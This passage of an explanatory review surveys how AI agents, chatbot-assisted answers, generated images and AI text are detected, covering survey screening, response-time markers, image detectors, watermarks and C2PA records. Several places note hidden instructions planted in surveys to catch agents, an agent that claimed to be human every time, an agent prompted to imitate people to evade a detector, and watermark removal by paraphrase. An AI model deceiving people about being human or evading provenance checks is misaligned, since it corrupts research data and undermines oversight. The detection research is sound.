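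The results also depend on how an agent reads a page. Hidden instructions did not work on Operator, which seemed to read pages as people see them, but they worked well enough on newer agents for Zhang and colleagues to include them. Some commercial agents openly disclose AI use or refuse to complete surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked three agents to complete surveys in February 2026. Gemini refused in all 90 attempts, and Claude refused in all 30 where the survey asked participants not to use AI. Perplexity's agent finished 28 surveys and admitted using AI in 27. A year earlier, Operator had claimed to be human every time, without being told to lie. Honesty therefore varies by product and is a poor basis for screening.

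Careless or dishonest people may still damage more surveys than agents do. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in human data quality between platforms had an effect several times larger than agents or chatbot help did. Litman reaches the same conclusion from more than ten years of work on the problem in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

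Removing bad respondents is difficult, whether they are human or AI. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three screening methods on 11,114 Americans who took a survey in November 2024. None worked reliably, and matching respondents to a voter register increased the error because it removed genuine people.

### How common chatbot help is

Estimates of how many survey participants get help from a chatbot vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Copying and pasting are the usual signs. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. This is at best an upper limit, because people may copy a question for other reasons, such as looking up a word. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating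 LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a follow-up in which the researchers blocked pasting. Only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% gave answers containing "hazelnut", a word requested in white text that people could not see.

Xu and Malkin used a stricter rule in their survey about drones, which 250 people took in July and August 2025. They flagged participants as suspected AI users for copying at least ten words of the survey and pasting at least ten words from elsewhere, for pasting as many times as there were open-ended questions, or for admitting they had used AI. They flagged 8% of participants in the basic survey on Prolific, which was only four of 50 people, and 83.7% on MTurk. They could not confirm what any participant had done.

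When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 participants suspected of using chatbots named a scientist (six of them Alan Turing), compared with one of the other 153. But 41 of the 46 came from MTurk, compared with only eight of the 153, so some of the differences may reflect the platform rather than chatbot use. The platform difference may also explain why suspected participants did worse on a comprehension question that leading chatbots answer easily (67.4% correct, compared with 90.9%). Xu and Malkin suggest that these people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly.

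MTurk data was poor even when copy and paste was blocked. At least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open-ended question. On Prolific, four in 50 participants were suspected of using AI, compared with none when participants were asked to avoid it, a difference small enough to be chance.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the number of keystrokes with the length of each answer. Among 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025, about 9% submitted text that they could not have typed in the survey, despite measures to discourage cheating. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. In simulations, this much undetected help made measured effects up to 10% smaller. A 10% smaller effect needs about 23% more participants, because the required sample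 size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. In the study's own simulations, the increase was up to 30%.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, matching ChatGPT histories donated by regular users to records of the surveys they had completed. These workers used ChatGPT in 1% of 712,930 submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Yet 68% of these workers had used it at least once, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

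A rate of 1% across submissions is compatible with a rate of 9% among participants in particular studies. The keystroke studies asked for written answers, where a chatbot saves the most effort, while Guntuku's data covered more than 127,000 studies of all kinds. The 1% could also be too low, since workers may have used other chatbots, and those with the most to hide may not have donated their histories. Nor can the data rule out agents on panels, because an agent's operator would have little reason to donate a history.

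The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common AI-written answers are. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that the company's check for AI-written answers had a false positive rate of 0.6% in testing and that 98.7% of its flags were correct. Both figures can hold only if at least 31% of the tested answers were AI-written. If 8% of answers in a real survey were AI-written and the check caught them all, about 94% of its flags would be correct. If only 1% were AI-written, about 63% of its flags would be correct, and more than a third of the people it flagged would not have used AI. Guntuku also found that half of the assisted submissions involved answers such as multiple-choice selections, which the platform's detector for open-ended text does not examine.

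### The dispute over response times

Psychologists also run online experiments in which response times matter more than the answers. In a Posner cueing task, a signal directs attention to part of the screen, a target appears there or elsewhere, and the participant responds as quickly as possible. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) ran such a task with 39 Prolific participants and suspected that several were bots.

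They had no recordings of real bots, so they simulated one by drawing each response time independently from a bell curve. They then compared every participant with the simulation on three markers.

People's response times normally have a long tail on the slow side, because a lapse in attention can delay a response a great deal but nobody can respond much faster than usual. The suspected bots' times followed a bell curve almost perfectly. People's times also tend to vary more in conditions where they are slower on average, but the suspected bots' times showed no such relationship. Finally, people's response times usually correlate with those in earlier trials, perhaps because alertness rises and falls slowly, whereas the suspected bots' times showed almost no such autocorrelation.

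A participant did not have to show all three signs. Van der Stigchel and colleagues took the mixture of signs as a hint that bots differ in sophistication, and called for routine screening of all online response-time data, including published datasets.

Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed their data and compared it with data from a similar offline task. The comparison showed that the concerns were unfounded, because unusual response times do not imply a bot. The offline experiment provides the control that the original analysis lacked. If participants known to be human also produce an unusual pattern, researchers can't use that pattern to identify a program.

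Chance alone can make many people look suspicious. If each marker looks abnormal in 5% of people and the markers are independent, about 14% of people will look abnormal on at least one of the three, or five or six in a group of 39. The second marker is especially unreliable because it relies on a correlation across only six experimental conditions. If the true correlation between a person's average time and its variability is 0.5, roughly one person in eight will show no positive correlation in a sample of six.

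The original researchers and a new colleague replied in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*. They accepted that Chetverikov had "convincingly demonstrated" that the markers could not establish that bots were present in their data. They still maintained their general warning, and published videos of bots, created by prompting alone, completing three standard behavioural tasks. The videos are evidence that such bots are possible, but without the markers there is no longer any evidence that bots took part in the original experiment.

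The markers also miss some real agents. In *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test*, Huskey, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an agent for a related task and compared it with 796 people. Its response times were about as skewed as people's and no closer to a bell curve. Its autocorrelation was unusually high, whereas Van der Stigchel and colleagues had looked for bots with almost none. A screen based on their simulation would probably have passed this agent and flagged some people. But building the agent took seven rounds of revision and repeated access to its results, so widespread use of such agents is unlikely for now. Chetverikov had also argued that a bot for a single task would not be worth building.

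Detection depends heavily on having data from real agents. In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues had an agent complete a reading task in which participants choose the next word of a sentence from two options. Its average speed and accuracy closely matched people's. A classifier trained only on human data, which flags anything unusual, caught every agent run, but only 35% of its flags were correct. The rest were people with unusual response patterns.

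When the researchers added a second classifier trained on both people and agents, the combination made no errors. It used response times and accuracy together with effects that reading research predicts, such as slower responses to long or rare words. The agent also exaggerated the pause people make at the end of a sentence. After the researchers told the agent to imitate people on every measure the detector used, the classifier still caught 90% of its runs without flagging any people. The researchers tested one agent on one task and did not report whether retraining the classifier on the adjusted agent would catch the other 10%.

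## Generated images from 2020 to 2026

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, far more than a set of survey answers or response times. Even a faint regularity in how a program produces those numbers can therefore add up to strong evidence. This fits Aczel and colleagues' finding that detectors generally do better on larger images. The first regularity researchers relied on came from how early generators enlarged their pictures.

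### The pattern left by upsampling

In 2020 the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. One produces images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The first network starts from a list of random numbers and builds the image in stages, typically doubling its width and height each time. This enlargement is called upsampling.

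A common method of doubling the resolution inserts a zero after each value, then replaces every value with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, using weights that the network has learned. If one row of an evenly bright patch has the values 8, 8, 8, the zeros turn it into 8, 0, 8, 0, 8, 0. With weights of 0.9 for the value itself and 0.5 for each neighbour, the original positions become 7.2 and the inserted ones become 8, so the row is no longer even. This alternation disappears only if the middle weight equals the sum of the outer two, and training rarely makes them match exactly. In two dimensions the result is a faint checkerboard, and earlier doublings add patterns that repeat every four or eight pixels.

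These patterns are usually invisible, but a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves of different frequencies, shows them as regularly spaced spikes. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) reports that similar but subtler patterns sometimes occur in images from diffusion models, which largely replaced GANs.

GANs had enough in common for a detector to transfer between them. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2020), Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on images from a single GAN, some of which they had blurred or compressed, and it also recognised images from many other GANs.

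Many diffusion models remove noise from a compressed version of the picture and then enlarge the result, so they still use upsampling. But Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* that as generators improve, they imitate the fine detail that some detectors depend on, and that resizing or compression destroys these traces.

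Diffusion models have also changed since. Stable Diffusion 3.5 removes noise with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, whereas earlier versions used a convolutional network. Thakur and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on two earlier diffusion models could recognise pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. To keep the subject matter similar, they used a program to describe 10,000 human artworks and generated a new picture from each description. On new pictures from the earlier generators, the five detectors had accuracies between 92.6% and 99.7%, with human and generated art weighted equally. They mistook many of the newer generator's pictures for human art, though they still rarely labelled human art as generated.

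Subject matter can't easily explain this loss, but a test with only one new generator can't show whether the loss came from its transformer or some other improvement. The new pictures still differed from human art. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, they were 0.018 from the human pictures, while two random halves of the human collection were almost 0 apart. None of the five detectors had trained on the new pictures, so the test doesn't show how much of the loss retraining would have reversed.

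### Detection by release date

*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison by date, with tests of many detectors on 24 public image collections. In the table below, SimplicityPrevails is the best earlier detector in those tests. It is a simple classifier that uses the output of a large vision network and was trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 generator. SaySee is the paper's own detector.

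| Generator released | Generators | SimplicityPrevails (AUROC) | SaySee (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 18 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| 2023 | 6 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| 2024 | 11 | 0.944 | 0.992 |
| First half of 2025 | 13 | 0.937 | 0.986 |
| Second half of 2025 | 14 | 0.882 | 0.964 |
| 2026 | 5 | 0.788 | 0.950 |

SaySee detects generated images without learning from any. It uses a vision-language model, which converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers so that a picture's numbers are close to those of its description. Subtracting the numbers for "a real image" from those for "an AI-generated image" gives a direction, and a picture's score depends on how far it lies in that direction. This alone gave an average AUROC of 0.935 across the 24 collections. The full method raised this to 0.982 by averaging many pairs of descriptions and correcting for file format, subject and type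 of image, using only real images to measure their effects.

The table mixes the effect of release date with differences between collections, because older and newer generators mostly appear in different collections, with different real images and file formats. For the 15 collections that name the generator of each image, Xu and colleagues compared each generator's images with all the real images in the same collection. They averaged the results by release date, so a generator that appears in three collections counts three times.

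The last row is especially uncertain. Judging by how the published averages combine, its five generators seem to have only about ten results between them. Two of the ten probably come from MLLMGenSet, a collection of mostly text layouts generated by GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. The collection's makers also processed and enlarged half of these images. On this collection, SimplicityPrevails has an AUROC of 0.615 and SaySee 0.875. Without those two results, their averages for 2026 would be roughly 0.83 and 0.97. SimplicityPrevails would still have declined sharply, but SaySee would have done no worse on generators from 2026 than on those from late 2025.

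SaySee's errors also suggest that content and processing matter more here than the generator. At its normal threshold, it missed 72% of the original files in MLLMGenSet and 92% of the processed ones. In another collection, it missed at most 4% of the GPT Image 2 images.

### Old training data

Part of SimplicityPrevails's decline comes from its training images rather than from a weaker trace. Xu and colleagues trained a similar classifier on about 320,000 real and generated images, again using Stable Diffusion 1.4, but gave it the same vision model that SaySee uses. The classifier's AUROC was 0.989 on standard benchmarks and 0.906 on collections of recent generators, while SaySee's was 0.997 and 0.963. Training on an old generator therefore lowered performance only slightly on the standard benchmarks, but much more on images from recent generators.

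The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifier used a reduced-size copy of each picture, while SaySee used five full-resolution crops. When the classifier used the same crops, its average AUROC over all 24 collections rose from 0.952 to 0.969, still below SaySee's 0.982. Some of that gain came from traces of file compression.

SaySee could also have benefited from seeing new generators' images when its vision-language model was trained on web material. A second version rules this out for 19 of the generators, because its model was released in April 2025, before any of them. Its average AUROC on those 19 was 0.941, compared with 0.987 on earlier generators. New generators therefore still share something with older ones that a detector can recognise without examples from the new ones. However, the vision-language model needs to have learned about generated images in general. CLIP,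 a model from 2021, had an AUROC of only 0.557 with the basic pair of sentences, perhaps because it had encountered few such images.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many generated images. On the collections of recent generators, SaySee caught 76.5% of generated images at a threshold that flagged 1.5% of real ones. On the standard benchmarks, it caught 96.9% while flagging 0.2% of real images.

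### Compression and file formats

Most real photographs in these collections are JPEG files, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail. Generated images are often PNG files, which keep every pixel value. A detector can therefore do well by recognising the file format, even though both real and generated images can be saved in either one.

Xu and colleagues further trained SaySee's vision model on full-resolution crops from a dataset in which every real image was a JPEG and every generated image was a PNG. The resulting detector performed very well on similar data but caught only 1.2% of generated images saved as JPEGs.

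To measure how much existing detectors rely on format, the researchers made four versions of 7,200 images: the original, two compressed versions and one that imitated three rounds of reposting on social media. They then tested the detectors on all 16 combinations of a version for the real images and a version for the generated ones. NPR, a 2024 detector that looks for the relations between neighbouring pixels that upsampling produces, averaged an AUROC of 0.486, about the same as guessing (0.5). Its lowest score was 0.132. NPR had scored 0.986 on GenImage, a popular benchmark with JPEG photographs and generated images in other formats. Much of that score probably came from differences in compression rather than traces of upsampling.

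The next table separates standard benchmarks, images collected mostly from the web and social platforms, and images from recent generators.

| Detector | Standard benchmarks (AUROC) | Web and social platforms (AUROC) | Recent generators (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD (2023) | 0.760 | 0.496 | 0.435 |
| B-Free (2025) | 0.959 | 0.855 | 0.671 |
| DDA (2025) | 0.970 | 0.903 | 0.791 |
| SimplicityPrevails (2026) | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.872 |
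| SaySee (2026) | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.963 |

B-Free lost about 0.10 on images from the web, which platforms had resized and compressed, and nearly three times as much on recent generators. SimplicityPrevails lost almost nothing on images from the web but about 0.10 on recent generators. Newer detectors thus seem to cope much better with compression, but unfamiliar generators remain a problem. These results don't fully separate the two effects, because most of the web collections don't list the generators, some of which may also be recent.

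### Images posted on X

Signed metadata is often lost when people repost a picture, so a social platform may have only the pixels to examine. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested detectors on pictures that had circulated on X. They used Community Notes, a system in which users add corrections to misleading posts. From posts made between 2023 and 2025, they took 10,866 images that the notes indicated were AI-generated and an equal number of real images with misleading captions, matched by year.

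Six detectors judged the images without further training. Three were specialised, and three were general-purpose models that can examine images. The table shows the four with reported figures for both the start and end of the period.

| Detector | Generated images caught, early 2023 | Generated images caught, late 2025 | Real images flagged, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
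| B-Free (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

False positive rates stayed fairly stable, so the detectors hadn't simply become less likely to flag pictures of any kind. By late 2025, RINE flagged generated images only slightly more often than real ones.

Compression probably helps explain why the specialised detectors did so poorly even in 2023, but it can't easily explain the decline. All the images came from X, and a change in how X processes pictures should also have affected the real ones. The decline more likely came from newer generators combined with detectors trained on older ones. The general-purpose models may also have declined because their training data included some of the older images, which would make their early results look too good.

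The labels are another source of error. Chrysidis and colleagues assigned them using keywords and Gemma 3, one of the models they later tested. They gave Gemma 3 the notes as well as the posts. In a manual check, 91% of the labels for AI-generated images were right. If the other 9% were real pictures, a detector that detected 75% of generated images and flagged 31% of real ones would appear to detect 71% of generated images. That 4-point difference is too small to explain RINE's fall of 35 percentage points, unless labelling became much worse over time.

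The sample also includes only images that somebody recognised as generated. The most convincing ones may never have received a note, so detectors could miss an even larger share of all generated images on X.

General-purpose models can also use a picture's content. All three identified a picture of the pope with a rainbow flag as generated, probably because the scene was implausible, while the specialised detectors missed it. The specialised detectors were right and the general-purpose models wrong about another picture, which supposedly showed former president Joe Biden in a plausible setting. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of detector rely on different signs, so combining them might help.

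### Retraining on 26 recent generators

None of these tests retrained a detector on the newest images. Ding, Wang and colleagues did so in *AIGI-26* (2026), using 126,600 images from 26 generators (14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026) and an equal number of real images on similar subjects. They saved every image as a JPEG and removed the metadata so that detectors could not use the file format.

The first test used 15 published detectors as released. Most were right about half the time, no better than guessing, because they labelled nearly every image real. Three detected at most 0.2% of the generated images. Lowering the threshold for labelling an image generated would not have helped much, because the detectors' scores also did not separate generated images from real ones well. FreqNet, which examines the frequency spectrum, had the highest accuracy, at 55.4%.

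The researchers then trained the detectors on 5% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The table shows the accuracy of five of them, including Wang's classifier from 2020. The last two columns show how the retrained detectors did on two other collections.

| Detector | As released | After retraining | Retrained, on DailyBench | Retrained, on Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's classifier (2020) | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
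| LGrad (2023) | 49.9% | 55.0% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| NPR (2024) | 51.8% | 70.5% | 63.1% | 67.9% |
| AIDE (2025) | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| LTD (2026) | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 66.3% |

The 2020 design caught 9.4% of the generated images before retraining and 86.6% afterwards. The new generators therefore still left a trace it could learn, and it had failed mainly because it was trained to detect a different one. LGrad improved much less after retraining on the same images, so some designs discard evidence that others use.

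Retraining did not restore the earlier reliability. The 2020 design now wrongly flagged 16.9% of real images, up from 3.8%. Because the training and test images came from the same 26 generators, the results on the other two collections are a better guide to how a retrained detector would do in practice. No detector in the study, including the researchers' own, exceeded 69.8% on either collection.

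Most of this further loss came from real images wrongly flagged as generated. On DailyBench, the retrained 2020 design still caught 83.5% of the generated images, but it also flagged 51.2% of the real ones. LTD flagged about 90% of the real ones. The detectors had apparently learned to distinguish recent generators' images from one particular set of web pictures, so they misjudged other real pictures. Compression may have contributed, even though all the images were JPEGs. The real ones came from the web, so many had probably been compressed before, and saving a picture again doesn't fully erase the marks of earlier compression. Detector makers therefore need a broad range of current real images as well as images from new generators.

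SaySee had an AUROC of 0.957 on DailyBench. Ding and colleagues processed the images differently, so their results aren't directly comparable, but SaySee's result suggests that the poor scores there aren't due to a lack of evidence in the images. Giakoumoglou and colleagues warn that adapting a large vision network too freely makes it memorise the traces of particular generators. They gave their own detector only brief additional training, and it had an average AUROC of 0.974 on 14 generators it had not been trained on.

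Frequency traces have not disappeared either. Ding and colleagues built a detector that combines frequency statistics with texture and colour features, and it was right 88.5% of the time on their collection. A version using only frequency statistics was right 70.6% of the time. It shrank larger images to 128 pixels before analysing them, which removes much of the finest detail, so it probably relied on coarser patterns than the old checkerboard.

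### How well people do

People have become worse at recognising generated images too. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis by Das published by Epoch AI, reports that US adults correctly identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The earlier figure covers only Midjourney, so part of the difference may come from Midjourney's style rather than its age.

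Results also depend heavily on which images researchers choose. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports 62% accuracy over about 287,000 judgements in an online quiz. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports 54%, but on 120 cases chosen to be difficult. In an experiment with 50,444 participants, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy depended on the complexity of the scene, the kinds of flaws in the image, how long people could look at it and whether someone had hand-picked the generated images. Casually chosen images could therefore be easier to detect than carefully selected ones from the same generator, so average scores from different studies are a poor measure of how fast generators have improved.

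Practice alone brought limited improvement in the test with difficult cases, but instruction can help more, at least with faces. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that teaching people which visual cues to look for nearly doubled their accuracy, so some generated faces still contain visible flaws that untrained viewers overlook.

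## Watermarks, signed records and disclosure rules

Accidental traces tend to become less useful as generated material gets closer to genuine material, as the falling detection of unmarked images suggests. A watermark, which the generator's maker adds with a secret key, would remain detectable even if a model wrote exactly as people do. Someone without the key could then only guess who had written a text, but someone with it could check whether the word choices match the key more often than expected by chance. The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved still applies, but for the person with the key, the relevant distance is between human text and text generated with that particular key.

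A watermark works only if the generator's maker adds it and lets others check for it. The generator must also have more than one acceptable way to continue, and enough of the marked choices must survive later editing. A better model can therefore be harder to watermark if its answers vary less. For example, if a model almost always answers 17 when asked for a number, there is almost no choice for a watermark to influence.

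### A text watermark step by step

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme that favours some tokens over others. Before the model chooses each token, a program combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest. The division looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The program then raises the model's scores for the favoured tokens by a fixed amount, and the model draws its next token as usual.

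Suppose the favoured tokens make up half the vocabulary and the higher scores triple their odds. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is favoured, its probability rises from 50% to 75%. If the model is 99% sure of a token that isn't favoured and the alternatives are all favoured, their combined probability rises only from 1% to about 3%, so the watermark rarely changes the outcome.

To test a passage, the detector reproduces the division for each token and counts how many tokens were favoured. It needs the key but not the model. In unmarked text of 200 tokens, about 100 will be favoured by chance. If the passage contains 130, the test statistic is

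z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × ½ × ½) = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24.

About one unmarked 200-token passage in 70,000 would contain 130 or more favoured tokens by chance. Longer passages give stronger evidence. At the same 65% share of favoured tokens, a 100-token passage gives a z of only 3.0, while an 800-token passage gives 8.5. The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated word pair only once. Otherwise a phrase that happened to match the key would count as new evidence every time it recurred.

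### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text changes how the program draws from the model's probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. Anthropic uses a version of this method, and its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and readers won't mind which.

Suppose a model gives "overcast" and "grey" each a probability of one half as the next word. In the simplest version of SynthID-Text, the program draws two candidates from these probabilities. It uses a key and the preceding few tokens to assign each word a value of 0 or 1, then chooses the candidate with the higher value. If "overcast" has a 1 and "grey" a 0, "grey" is chosen only if both draws produce it, which happens 25% of the time. The values may be reversed after other preceding words, so each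 word still appears half the time in the long run. The full method runs a tournament of several rounds, with new values in each. Every extra round doubles the number of candidates and strengthens the watermark.

A detector with the key averages the values of the words in a text. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and 0.625 for marked text in this one-round example. When one word is nearly certain to come next, both candidates are usually that word and the tournament has no effect. In Anthropic's example, the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica".

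Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no difference in users' ratings. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that Google ran this test itself and published only totals. The researchers tested the open-source version of Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, on two open models. For each of 500 questions, they generated a watermarked answer, an unwatermarked answer from the same random seed (the number that starts the random draws) and an unwatermarked answer from a different seed. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers shows how much ordinary runs differ. They also had the models solve 364 programming problems.

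| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with a different seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Programs that passed their tests, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Programs that passed their tests, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Marked prose caught at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose caught at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
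| AUROC for prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC for code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detection rates are at a 1% false positive rate. The watermark made no more difference to prose than a new random seed, and a third model that compared the answers showed almost no preference. Llama's programs became slightly worse, by more than chance would easily explain.

More seriously, the detector could barely recognise watermarked code. Over a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had so little choice in what to write. Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest detector, which averages the values, so a trained one might catch more. They also could not test Claude or Gemini, whose settings are secret.

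### Length, editing and translation

OpenAI developed a text watermark called textGrain. For each token, it prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities that average to the original ones, and the key decides which version to use. In OpenAI's tests, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

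The drop to 17% in the title is steep partly because textGrain and SynthID-Text both use the four preceding tokens to determine which tokens to favour. Replacing one token therefore also spoils the test for the next four. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of positions keep their original token and context. In the worked example, the surplus of 30 favoured tokens would shrink to about 7, and z would fall to 1.0. If each test used only one preceding token, 56% of positions would be unaffected and z would be 2.4.

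Real edits are rarely scattered so evenly. Earlier studies that Nemecek and colleagues review found that a mark survives light editing, or being mixed with someone's own writing, as long as enough marked tokens remain. Paraphrasing by a second model weakens the mark considerably, and translation removes it. However, if Claude does the translating, the result carries Claude's mark, because Claude chose every word. Nemecek and colleagues also cite a proof that someone who can judge the quality of rewrites can eventually remove any watermark that preserves quality.

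Detection also varies by language. OpenAI translated 500 prompts into the EU's official languages and found detection rates from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish at a 1% false positive rate. It then strengthened the watermark in the languages with rates below 60%.

These figures are well below the roughly 97% that Pangram 4.1 caught without a watermark, but the tests used different texts, and the watermark does much better on long ones. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a reconstruction of textGrain caught 99.9% of 1,000-token passages. A watermark's main advantage over Pangram is that it should keep working on the maker's next model without retraining. The maker should also be able to calculate the watermark's false positive rate in advance, but that calculation has turned out to be less reliable than the watermark's developers expected.

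### False alarms

The false positive rate for most watermarks is calculated as an average over random keys, but a company picks one key and uses it for everything. Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag 10% of it. The average false positive rate is the promised 1%, but a company that picked one of the bad keys would have a rate of 10%.

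Bad keys exist because human writing is repetitive. In the scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, if a key favours "the" after "of", almost any English text will contain too many favoured tokens. Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys per watermark, typically on 10,000 unmarked passages from each collection. Their target false-positive rate was 1%, and they counted a key as bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of passages. On the worst collection, 14.7% of keys were bad for the Kirchenbauer scheme and 4.5% for the reconstructed textGrain. Longer contexts reduce the problem because any particular run of five tokens is rare, but they also make the watermark more fragile.

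SynthID-Text has a trained detector whose threshold must be set using a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues set it using ordinary web pages, the detector worked well on other pages from the same collection. On Python code, it performed badly with every key, and on average it flagged over a third of the unmarked programs as watermarked. They believe that companies use a version of this detector but could not confirm it. A company could also set a separate threshold for code.

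For watermarks with a calculated false positive rate, a stricter threshold solves the problem. If the average rate over all keys is 0.0025%, at most 0.5% of keys can be bad, meaning that their own rate is above 0.5%, because any more would push the average higher. The chance of picking a bad key plus the chance of a false alarm with a good one is then at most 1%. None of the tested keys was bad at this threshold. The passage with 130 favoured tokens out of 200 would still count as marked, but one with 65 out of 100 would not. The detection rate for 1,000-token passages hardly changed for textGrain, but it fell from 99.4% to 89.4% for GaussMark, which puts the mark in the model's weights.

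A detector can also correctly identify a watermark and still mislead people about who wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy up or translate their own drafts could give them an AI signature. Anthropic replies that Claude chooses so few words when proofreading that the mark may not be detectable. Given how the method works, this is plausible for grammar corrections but less so for a thorough polish. Nobody outside the company has measured how much editing makes the mark detectable, and Anthropic acknowledges that the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

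### Signed metadata and signed requests

The main standard for attaching signed metadata to a file comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records are also called Content Credentials. The software that creates or edits a picture records what it did, adds a digest (a short code calculated from the file's content) and signs the record with a private key. A viewer's software recalculates the digest and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed the picture without updating the record, the digests no longer match.

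Such a record can contain much more than a watermark. An example in OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* gives the company that signed an image, the model that generated it and the time to the second. The record is also much easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots as possible causes. Nothing then shows that the picture ever had a record.

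OpenAI therefore also puts Google's SynthID watermark into the pixels of its images. The watermark can survive a screenshot, though heavy cropping or compression may destroy it. If OpenAI's public checking tool finds neither a signed record nor a watermark, the result is inconclusive about where the image came from.

Web Bot Auth uses signatures to let websites verify which company runs a visiting AI agent. The company publishes a public key, and the agent signs part of each request with the matching private key. A signature is harder to fake than an ordinary browser name because it requires the private key. But Wang and colleagues point out that the system is voluntary, so malicious operators can leave requests unsigned. A website that wants to recognise these unsigned agents still has to rely on accidental traces in how they type and move the pointer.

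### Which products carry marks

Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year but had not released it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI's stated concerns at the time included that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at scale, and that watermarking would burden non-native speakers who rely on AI help.

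OpenAI began adding C2PA records to images in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface would also carry SynthID watermarks, and released a preview of its public checking tool. It added audio in July. In October it introduced a text watermark for ChatGPT users in the EU and for developers anywhere who switch it on. The public tool doesn't check text, but research and academic institutions can apply for access to the text detector, which OpenAI grants case by case.

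Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 and has made the method open source. Anthropic decided to watermark text worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe. By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including many released before the EU's rules took effect. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings. Anyone can use Anthropic's tool for checking C2PA records in files, but only selected organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, can use its text detector.

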